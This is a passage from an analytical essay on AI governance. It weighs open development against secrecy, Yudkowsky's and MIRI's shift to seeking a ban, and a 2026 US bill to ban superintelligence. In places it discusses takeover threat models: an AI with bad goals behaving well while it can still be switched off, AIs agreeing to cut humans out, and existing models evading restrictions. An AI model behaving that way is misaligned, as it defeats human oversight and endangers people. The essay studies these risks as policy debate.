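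Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, applied the argument to open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024 with the model Llama 3.1. He expected open models to cause less unintended harm because more people could examine them. He also argued that if everybody has models of about the same generation, governments and large institutions, which have the computing power to run far more copies, should be able to check an individual or small group that intends harm. He thought secrecy would fail against hostile states, since spies could steal a model that fits on a portable drive.

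Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so publishing them cost it less than it would have cost its competitors. The weak point in his safety argument is the assumption that the side with more computing power wins. This assumption is plausible for spam or fraud, where defenders can filter millions of messages. It is much less clear for an engineered disease, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and defenders need factories, hospitals and public cooperation as well as computers.

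### Buyers who refuse harmful products

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil claimed that an "open free-market system" was the best way to get human values into AI and argued against secret government programmes. Kurzweil (2024) restated the idea in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, arguing that people will create AI to solve real problems and that each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, so developers have strong reasons to make it beneficial. Since AI grows out of the whole economy, he expected it to reflect the values of the people in it.

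Markets punish products that noticeably hurt their buyers, but they are worse at punishing products that hurt other people, and people buy weapons because they can harm others. A second objection follows from Kurzweil's own article, which says that people will be unable to understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI, just as the best human Go player could not fully follow the explanations of a program far above his level. Buyers would then have to judge such a system by its past behaviour, and a system with bad goals might behave well for as long as people could still switch it off. Kurzweil also conceded that military powers will have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and may neglect safety.

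Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, objected to Kurzweil's claim that AI will share people's values because "it will be us". Hibbard replied that it would be the wealthy and powerful first. Kurzweil's reasoning would also leave nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too. Hibbard also noted that Kurzweil and Joy had jointly argued in the New York Times on 17 October 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard considered AI more dangerous than any virus and saw no reason to give it weaker safeguards.

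Kurzweil could answer that AI has far more uses than a virus genome, so keeping AI secret would sacrifice more benefits. That distinction is reasonable, but it requires weighing the drawbacks of openness and secrecy for each technology. It also allows for withholding some AI models and publishing others.

Hibbard accepted one part of the case for many systems. He expected some people to build AIs that broke the rules, and wanted society to put its resources into law-abiding AIs that could detect and eliminate the rule-breaking ones. Unlike Kurzweil, he wanted a regulator to decide what counted as law-abiding.

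### Rivals who stay close together

Rivals can check one another only if they are roughly equal, and the economist Robin Hanson gave the fullest argument that they would be. He debated the question with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself from obscurity to world domination within weeks, while Hanson expected progress to spread across an economy of AI developers.

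Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to make tools that improve its other tools, and to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than from one group with a few brilliant ideas.

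Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions had not made Engelbart much better at inventing. He argued that an AI that redesigned its own mind would gain far more from each improvement, because the improved mind would design the next improvement.

Hanson then divided an AI system into its architecture (its most important and least separable features) and its content (the many small parts that developers can add or exchange). If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and most developers use common standards, the whole industry might grow very fast without one project getting far ahead. To break away, a project would need a rapid series of deep insights into architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective. Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he had seen no sign of such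 a series in AI research.

Yudkowsky doubted that differently designed AIs could exchange content. He argued that two of them might both learn what an apple is, but they would store the idea in different forms. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible styles and then converge on one.

Later events have supported parts of both accounts. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, most leading language models now use some version of it, and several companies have stayed fairly close to one another. This looks more like the industry Hanson described than one project rising unnoticed. But developers still spend vast sums training their own models, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that each system would do its own learning. Their main disagreement was about what happens when AIs do most of the work of improving AI, and experience from before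 that point cannot settle it.

Hanson also said that information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's supplies narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, while legal barriers to sharing widen it. So anyone who fears a single dominant winner should want more leaks and common standards. Competitors can also buy shares in each other. Hanson illustrated this with the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers during the First World War and a player whose nation is under threat can buy control of the attacker.

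Hanson did not expect competition to make AI safe without further rules. He wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any plausible harm their creations caused, just as the owner of a pit bull should be able to compensate the neighbours. Worried insurers would then demand tests and slow development. This is a sensible way to handle accidents of ordinary size, but no insurer could pay for human extinction, and no one would survive to make a claim. Hanson recognised part of this problem and conceded that extremely destructive creations might justify wider regulation.

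In his most damaging reply, Yudkowsky granted that the AIs might remain about as capable as one another. He argued that they could still become far more capable than humans, and that if they cared nothing for people, they would all gain by agreeing to cut people out of the system. Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and other institutions to keep peace with one another, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. Yet human societies have often protected their own members' property while taking it from outsiders. A balance among AI systems protects people only if some of the systems have a reason to include them.

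### No single owner

OpenAI was founded partly to guard against concentrated power. When it started as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, its founders wrote that AI should extend the wills of individual people and be spread as widely and evenly as possible. They encouraged their researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Two founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against misuse was for many people to have AI, because they would restrain the occasional bad actor.

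The argument depends on publication spreading power as well as knowledge, which it does only partly. Anyone can download a published model, but few can afford the data centres needed to train the next one or run millions of copies. Publication does make it harder for one owner to decide who may use AI at all. Cascio had similarly thought monopolies less likely to form when everyone understands how the products work.

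Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, accused Bostrom and Yudkowsky of an elitism that pointed towards AI built by a small, secret group or by government-approved researchers. Goertzel was building AGI himself, so such restrictions might have applied to him. He agreed with both men that progress could come suddenly and that superintelligence would far exceed any human mind. But he objected that their formal arguments showed only that terrible outcomes were possible, while people discussed those outcomes as if they were likely. This criticism is fair for some writing about AI. However, if there are many independent developers, it may be likely that at least one will cause a terrible outcome, even if each is unlikely to.

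### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky made this objection in 2001, before the chapter in which he used the image of dealing cards. He wrote then that a person who keeps turning over cards will eventually turn up the ace of spades. He imagined that each new superintelligence would found its own community in the solar system. Most would be good, and a few would be cruel but keep to themselves. Eventually one would be an aggressor and would consume everybody not protected by another superintelligence.

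He gave no probabilities, but suppose each system independently has a 5% chance of being an aggressor. The chance that ten systems are all safe is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one aggressor is about 40%. With a hundred systems, it is 99.4%.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the systems are independent. Real developers copy one another's methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the usual methods are sound and a 10% chance that they are unsound. If they are sound, each system has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, and if they are unsound, each has a 41% chance. Each system's overall chance of being an aggressor is still 5%, but the chance of at least one aggressor is now about 19% with ten systems and 67% with a hundred. In this example, shared methods make it less likely that any aggressor appears, but they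 make the outcome worse if the methods are unsound, because about four systems in ten are then aggressors and the others must fight them all at once.

The example also assumes that nobody can stop an aggressor, so a single one is enough for catastrophe. If defenders can usually stop an aggressor, the numbers change a great deal. The table keeps the original 5% and again treats the systems as independent.

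| Number of systems | No defence | Defenders stop 90% of aggressors | Defenders stop 99% of aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 39.4% |

Each figure is the chance that at least one aggressor succeeds. If the number of systems grows tenfold, defence has to fail a tenth as often to keep the danger constant.

Supporters of openness can reply that more systems also mean more defenders. Suppose every well-behaved system has its own 5% chance of stopping any given aggressor. With ten systems, the average number of successful aggressors is about 0.32. With a hundred it is about 0.04, even though there are ten times as many aggressors to begin with, so the larger group is safer. This reply has the same weakness as the original objection, since it treats the defenders as independent. If they share a design, an attack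 that gets past one may get past them all. The reply also assumes that all the defenders have time to act before the aggressor wins, which they would not if the attack were fast enough.

The deck of cards analogy therefore shows that the case for many developers depends on defence improving at least as fast as the number of systems grows, which is a much stronger claim than that most developers mean well. It does not show that having many developers must end in disaster. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that the contest between attack and defence, at the limits of technology, could go either way. He added that perfect defences would also allow horrors, because nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a community whose rulers tortured them. He preferred a single friendly AI underlying everything in the solar system, which is the concentration of power that Goertzel and OpenAI's founders feared.

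### What the most careless developer can do

A few days after OpenAI announced its founding, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responded with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a careful researcher, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence but waits until she has made it safe. If she has published her results, Dr. Amoral can download them and turn on a superintelligence before it is safe. Openness thus lets the least careful person with enough hardware decide when everyone faces the danger.

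Alexander thought openness made sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because publication would keep anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one to have it. But he thought AI was more likely to improve quickly and be hard to control, in which case publication would take away the time a careful team needs.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, answered the essay in a private email to his fellow founders in January 2016, which OpenAI published eight years later. He largely accepted the objection. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, because the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought sharing the science would still help recruit researchers in the meantime. So within a month of OpenAI's founding, one of the people running the best-known open laboratory had given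 up openness as a long-term principle.

A better reply to Alexander is that secrecy does not put Dr. Good in the lead. If Dr. Amoral leads and keeps his work secret, outsiders cannot see how careless he is or help correct him. Alexander's story supports secrecy only when the careful team is ahead and can keep its methods from leaking.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguished between openness about code, scientific results, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expected openness to be mostly good in the short and medium term, because useful technology would spread faster. He was less sure about openness near the arrival of superintelligence. It would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits to itself, but it would keep competitors closer together, leaving the leader less time to work on safety before being overtaken. He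 favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

That compromise keeps much of the benefit of having many people look for flaws, without giving everyone the finished system. Cascio would presumably object that outsiders cannot check claims about a system they aren't allowed to examine. A developer could partly answer this objection by giving independent testers access, but then somebody has to choose the testers, and the public has to trust them.

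### Resilience and defensive technology

More recent supporters have tried to explain where the defence would come from. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new tools. They oppose non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in a few hands, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. And if everyone depends on a few companies, a failure at one can hurt everybody.

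Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm from any source. One reason is that a user's intent is often unclear from what they ask a model to do. The same request for a persuasive email might come from a salesman or a fraudster. An email filter or a bank has more context, so they would put the main defences there. They also note that software developers can use AI to find the faults in their own programs before attackers do.

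These points are strong against misuse, particularly misuse that society can survive and learn from, but much weaker against a sudden loss of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too speculative to guide policy. A resilient society recovers from harm and learns from it, so the policy only works if society survives the first disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that non-proliferation would make society more fragile if change is gradual, as they expect. Either policy could therefore do harm if its supporters are wrong about the speed of progress.

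Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the fast scenarios more seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving a central authority power over them. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that protection should not come from a single authority.

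Buterin's plan is better than a general hope that defenders will keep up, because it names things to build, most of which would be useful even if superintelligence never came. But clean air and secure software would not by themselves stop a hostile superintelligence, and Buterin did not claim that they were enough for every case. In a 2025 essay Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, accepted that everyone might have to stop at some point, and suggested as a fallback giving the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

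### Who holds the position now

OpenAI has moved far from its founding statement. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 without describing its architecture or training data. That year Sutskever said publicly that the company's early openness had been a mistake. In 2025 OpenAI again published the weights of two language models, called gpt-oss, but kept its strongest models closed.

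Meta has changed course too. A year after his essay on open source, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it published. Meta has still continued to publish the weights of some models. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish theirs more consistently. But a company may publish a model to win customers and researchers without believing that this makes the world safer.

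Kurzweil still wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed". Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin now make the most developed arguments for wide access, and they emphasise building defences more than publishing everything. The leading American developers compete hard but keep their best models closed. There is therefore competition of the kind Hanson envisaged, but without the many outside inspectors Cascio envisaged. People who cannot examine the most capable systems have to rely largely on what the developers and a few chosen testers tell them.

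## Banning superintelligence: the case for a legal prohibition

People who trust neither the engineers nor the competition among them tend to end up wanting a law. Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research. Most campaigners now want to forbid one product, superintelligence, and keep the rest of AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows a method that would make a superintelligence safe.
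2. If a superintelligence escapes human control, people cannot undo the failure.
3. Developers will not stop by themselves, because each expects the others to continue.
4. Therefore the law must stop them all.

Premise 1 is about what people know today. It does not imply that safety is impossible, so by itself it supports a ban that lasts until somebody finds a way to make superintelligence safe. Some people in the industry accept the premise. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

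Premise 2 distinguishes superintelligence from most dangerous technologies. Aircraft became safe largely because investigators studied crashes, but nobody could investigate a disaster that killed everyone. Those who expect gradual progress, as Hanson did, can reply that weaker systems will fail first, in ways people survive and learn from. This is probably true of many faults, but it is less reassuring about a system that could defeat its supervisors, because no weaker system can show how it would behave once it had that ability.

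The developers themselves provide the best evidence for premise 3. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same about slowing down. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Amodei went further at the end of November, delaying the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. The day after his announcement, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos unveiled an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. So a developer will sometimes slow down alone, but only by weeks, and its competitors carry on.

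The case for a ban also assumes that a law can stop the developers and that a failed attempt at a ban would not make the world more dangerous. Campaigners often leave these assumptions unstated. Yudkowsky once rejected bans because he doubted both.

### How Yudkowsky's institute came to want a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lost faith in its research before it took up politics. In 2017 it began a new line of technical work and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the work had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, no longer had enough hope in this research to make it their main effort.

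Yudkowsky set out his reasons for pessimism in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to rely on those methods the first time a system is strong enough to do so. Training also shapes a system's behaviour but doesn't determine its goals. Natural selection favoured humans who had many children, but it gave them desires that led to children only until they invented contraception. Nobody can yet read a network's goals from the billions of numbers inside it. He still thought the problem could be solved, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence within months.

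Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME magazine in March 2023, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would set a ceiling on training compute and lower it as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement.

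MIRI followed him in its strategy statement of January 2024. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy first, public communication second and technical research third, explaining that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The institute would therefore seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, so a developer can produce a superintelligence without understanding it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training compute.

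Yudkowsky's calculation from 2001 helps to explain the reversal. With his invented figures, an attempt to avoid AI needed about a 78% chance of success to be worthwhile. If going ahead instead carries a 95% risk and a failed ban a 99% risk, a ban needs little more than a 4% chance of success, since 0.96 × 0.99 is about 95%. These risks are only illustrative, but they are closer to his later view. Although he still thought a ban would be very hard to achieve, he had come to believe that the alternative was nearly hopeless.

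MIRI's experience is good evidence that its own approach did not work, but weaker evidence about alignment in general, because researchers elsewhere use different methods and work directly on the neural networks that companies now train. Most AI researchers are also far less pessimistic than MIRI. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of them in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5%. A person who agrees with that figure can still favour a ban, but must weigh the danger against what people would lose by waiting and the harm a badly made ban could do.

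### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The proposed prohibitions have become narrower and longer-lasting. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. Its early signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months so that the laboratories and outside experts could write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

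No leading laboratory paused in response, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, later that year. The request was hard to apply because there was no agreed scale of "power" and OpenAI had not said how much compute it had used to train GPT-4. Six months might have been enough to write rules for testing, but it was too short to solve the problems on Yudkowsky's list. He refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

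In October 2025 the same institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. They include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, along with public figures who seldom agree, such as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

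The Statement fits the premises better than the letter did, because its ban would last until the missing knowledge exists, rather than for a fixed period. But while the letter would have stopped the next model, the Statement would let companies keep training larger ones right up to superintelligence. Nobody can say in advance which training run would cross that line, so a law based on the Statement would have to stop developers some distance short of it. The signatories did not say how far short, or who would declare a consensus.

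Sanders first proposed a physical limit, a halt to the construction of new AI data centres. The March draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the letter and the Statement. Building sites are easy to find and define, but a moratorium would leave companies free to train more capable models in the data centres they already have.

In September 2026 legislators in two countries proposed banning superintelligence. In Britain the MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British ban would affect at least one frontier developer, although the company could move the work abroad. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP rather than the government. Few such bills become law, because the government controls most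 of Parliament's time.

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The table compares it with the campaigners' proposals.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of at least six months |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs, worldwide | No fixed date |
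| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| American bill, pause | Training or modifying models above a compute threshold | A working federal department with safety rules in force |
| American bill, ban | Superintelligence and some systems that approach it | Repeal by Congress |

The permanent ban goes further than the three premises justify. If scientists found a reliable method, premise 1 would be false, but superintelligence would still be illegal. Supporters can answer that Congress could repeal the law, and that the people who want to build such a system should have to win that vote. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but Congress rarely agrees on anything, so the ban might remain long after the reason for it had gone.

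### What the American bill would do

Accounts of the bill differ on its date and central definition. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 but did not introduce it that day. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk and others mistook the announcement for the introduction, which they dated to 3 September.

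The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. The same phrase appears in an earlier bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). By 23 September, Sanders and Casar had dropped "match". Their release that day, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains". The Standard's description of the introduced bills agrees, so "exceed" is the current wording.

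Dropping that one word significantly narrows the prohibition. The earlier wording would have permanently outlawed AGI, a system exactly as able as a person in most fields, which many companies openly want to build. The later wording permits AGI in principle, at least until it improves beyond that level.

The bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, even if it does not exceed human ability in most fields. To stop developers before they reach superintelligence, the bill covers systems with what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI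 Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human help.

The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of the new department would revise every year. That threshold is not high, since the European Union already uses it to decide which models face extra duties, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice as much. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. People could keep using models already on the market, but unless the rules make an exception for repairs, the ban on fine-tuning could prevent a developer from correcting a dangerous fault in one of them.

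A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with an advisory board of scientists, would run the regulatory system. Companies would need approval for their plans before developing a covered model, and again before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and its rules were in place, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules.

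The penalties resemble those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, a comparison the sponsors make. Company decision-makers and people working independently could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly break certain provisions. Others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. A company could lose its intellectual property and, under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", its legal existence.

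### What the public wants, and where the bills stand

Polls usually find majorities for slowing or stopping advanced AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after telling them that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for one. Between 58% and 61% supported it, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked its own version soon afterwards and estimated that 51% were in favour and 25% against.

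The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults along with its Statement in 2025. In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Because that figure combines support for a conditional ban with support for a permanent one, it does not show majority support for the permanent ban in the American bill. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British respondents favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

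Campaigners for a ban paid for the last two polls, so the questions deserve a close look. It is easy to agree that nobody should build a dangerous machine before proving it safe. None of these questions mentioned prison sentences or a new federal department, or asked people to suppose that China would continue development. Support might well have been lower if they had.

Elections are not much clearer evidence. Sanders said in December that voters had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI. But Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that November's local ballot measures concerned data centres. Of the roughly 45 measures, voters passed about 33 that were restrictive, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

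At the beginning of December 2026 both American bills were still in committee, the Senate bill in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill in Oversight and Government Reform. Sanders spoke for the ban on the Senate floor on 2 December and called AI a national emergency. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wanted the party to put it at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

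Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They would probably then need two thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which could make a legal definition harder to explain. Some people who fear the technology do not support the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

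### Is the definition too vague or too broad?

Regulators can't determine whether a system exceeds human ability in most domains until someone lists the domains and decides which humans to compare it with. Suppose they test a system on 100 kinds of work, and it beats the average adult at 80 of them and the leading specialist at 10. It is clearly a superintelligence if the standard is the average adult, but falls far short if the standard is the leading specialist. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't clearly define what it forbids, and a possible 20-year sentence would give them reason to examine this law closely.

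The part about destroying or disempowering humanity has a different weakness. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban defined by whatever might cause extinction cannot work, because the law has to act before the harm and nobody can safely test whether a system would cause it. The essay recommends clear thresholds like those in nuclear treaties, which forbid particular materials and activities that come before a bomb, and strict liability, which holds a developer responsible for crossing the threshold whatever it intended or believed. The American bill only partly follows this approach. Its clear compute threshold applies to the pause, while its prison terms require proof of recklessness.

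The list of precursor characteristics is easier to test for than superintelligence, but it may cover too many systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account. This objection is strong, because Sanders and Casar justify the bill partly with incidents in which existing models evaded their restrictions, and because a chatbot that bluffs at poker can deceive a human. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and the department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a model could stay legal once its developer had removed them. But developers do not know how to remove every trace of deception from a model. Legislators would need to set a limit for each trait, perhaps by naming tests and scores that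 the department could update.

These faults are serious, but drafting could correct many of them. A law can forbid training above a stated amount of compute without a licence and use the word "superintelligence" only in its preamble. Compute measures capability only roughly, so such a law would stop some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. People who accept premise 2 should still prefer a compute limit to a definition that sounds precise but that nobody can apply until it is too late.

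### Would a ban in one country help its rivals?

Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning and must keep winning. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) rejected the proposal the day it was announced, partly because it was unilateral. He still thought the country might need a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and certainly needed an AI agency.

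The strength of this objection depends on premise 1. If nobody can control a superintelligence, no country gains by building one first, and rivals share the same reason to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view, hence the "anyone" in their title. If a government could control one, a country that gave it up might be at the mercy of a country that hadn't. Leaders who are unsure may race because they fear that outcome, and racing would make a superintelligence that nobody can control more likely.

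The objection is stronger against the bill's pause than against its ban on superintelligence. American companies would stop training at a level they passed in 2023, while foreign competitors kept improving controllable systems that are useful to armies and businesses. A country with a long lead would lose little by pausing for a few months, but this pause has no fixed end. The sponsors want to address this by making a worldwide ban official American policy, pursued through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee concerned with the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. A domestic law could help in such talks by showing that the United States would accept the limits it asks of others. But it could also give China less reason to offer concessions, since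 the United States would already have limited itself. Congress could avoid this by passing a pause that takes effect only when other named countries adopt one, which is close to what Hassabis and Amodei said they would support.

### Would enforcement give the state too much power?

Many who favour open development fear a single owner of AI more than they fear AI itself, and a government that is allowed to inspect every advanced model and seize the companies that make them resembles such an owner. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about increasingly intrusive enforcement also applies here. Bostrom, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, conceded in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that reliable protection against very destructive and widely available technologies might require surveillance so extensive that it could support tyranny.

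Supporters of a ban can point out that governments already license drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants without becoming tyrannies, and that a handful of companies will hold the power if the state does not. Both replies have some force, but neither fully answers the worry that a president might approve the models of friendly companies and delay those of his critics. That worry is about licensing and applies less to a plain prohibition, because officials have no permits to sell or withhold if nobody may build a superintelligence. The American bill contains both a prohibition and licensing rules, so its opponents could consistently accept the ban on superintelligence while demanding that courts review every refusal of a licence.

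A prohibition loses this advantage if the state exempts itself. Companies would be forbidden to build the most powerful technology in the world, while an army or intelligence agency could build it in secret. That would create a greater risk of concentrated power than having no ban at all. In 2023, Yudkowsky refused to make any exception for governments or militaries. This condition protects liberty as well as safety, but it is also the one governments are least likely to accept.

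## Banning particular uses of AI

The European Union already forbids ten uses of AI, though no country has outlawed superintelligence. Diplomats have also spent more than a decade discussing a treaty on weapons that select their own targets. Bans on particular uses appeal to people who see real dangers in a technology but think Joy wanted to give up too much of it.

### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

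In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil wrote that they disagreed about how narrowly to define what people should give up. His main example of "fine-grained" relinquishment was an ethical guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Under the guideline, nanotechnologists would not develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. A machine that could copy itself only inside a factory, from materials the factory supplied, would still be acceptable.

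Kurzweil's second example was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "Broadcast Architecture", each machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can prevent unwanted copying. Living things cannot work this way because every cell contains its own DNA. Kurzweil thought this made nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in at least one respect.

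Kurzweil also quoted the terrorist Ted Kaczynski, an opponent of all modern technology, who had written that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil thought he was right that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, which is an awkward concession for someone who favours selective bans. The Foresight guideline still works because useful machines don't need the dangerous ability to multiply in a natural environment such as a forest, and manufacturers have no reason to want it.

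It is harder to find an ability that useful AI can do without. A similar rule might forbid AI systems that can copy themselves onto other people's computers, but that ability comes largely from skill at programming and managing networks, which customers pay for. The guideline also forbids a type of machine, whatever it is used for, so it is a very narrow development ban. Legislators dealing with AI have more often banned particular uses.

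### What the European Union forbids

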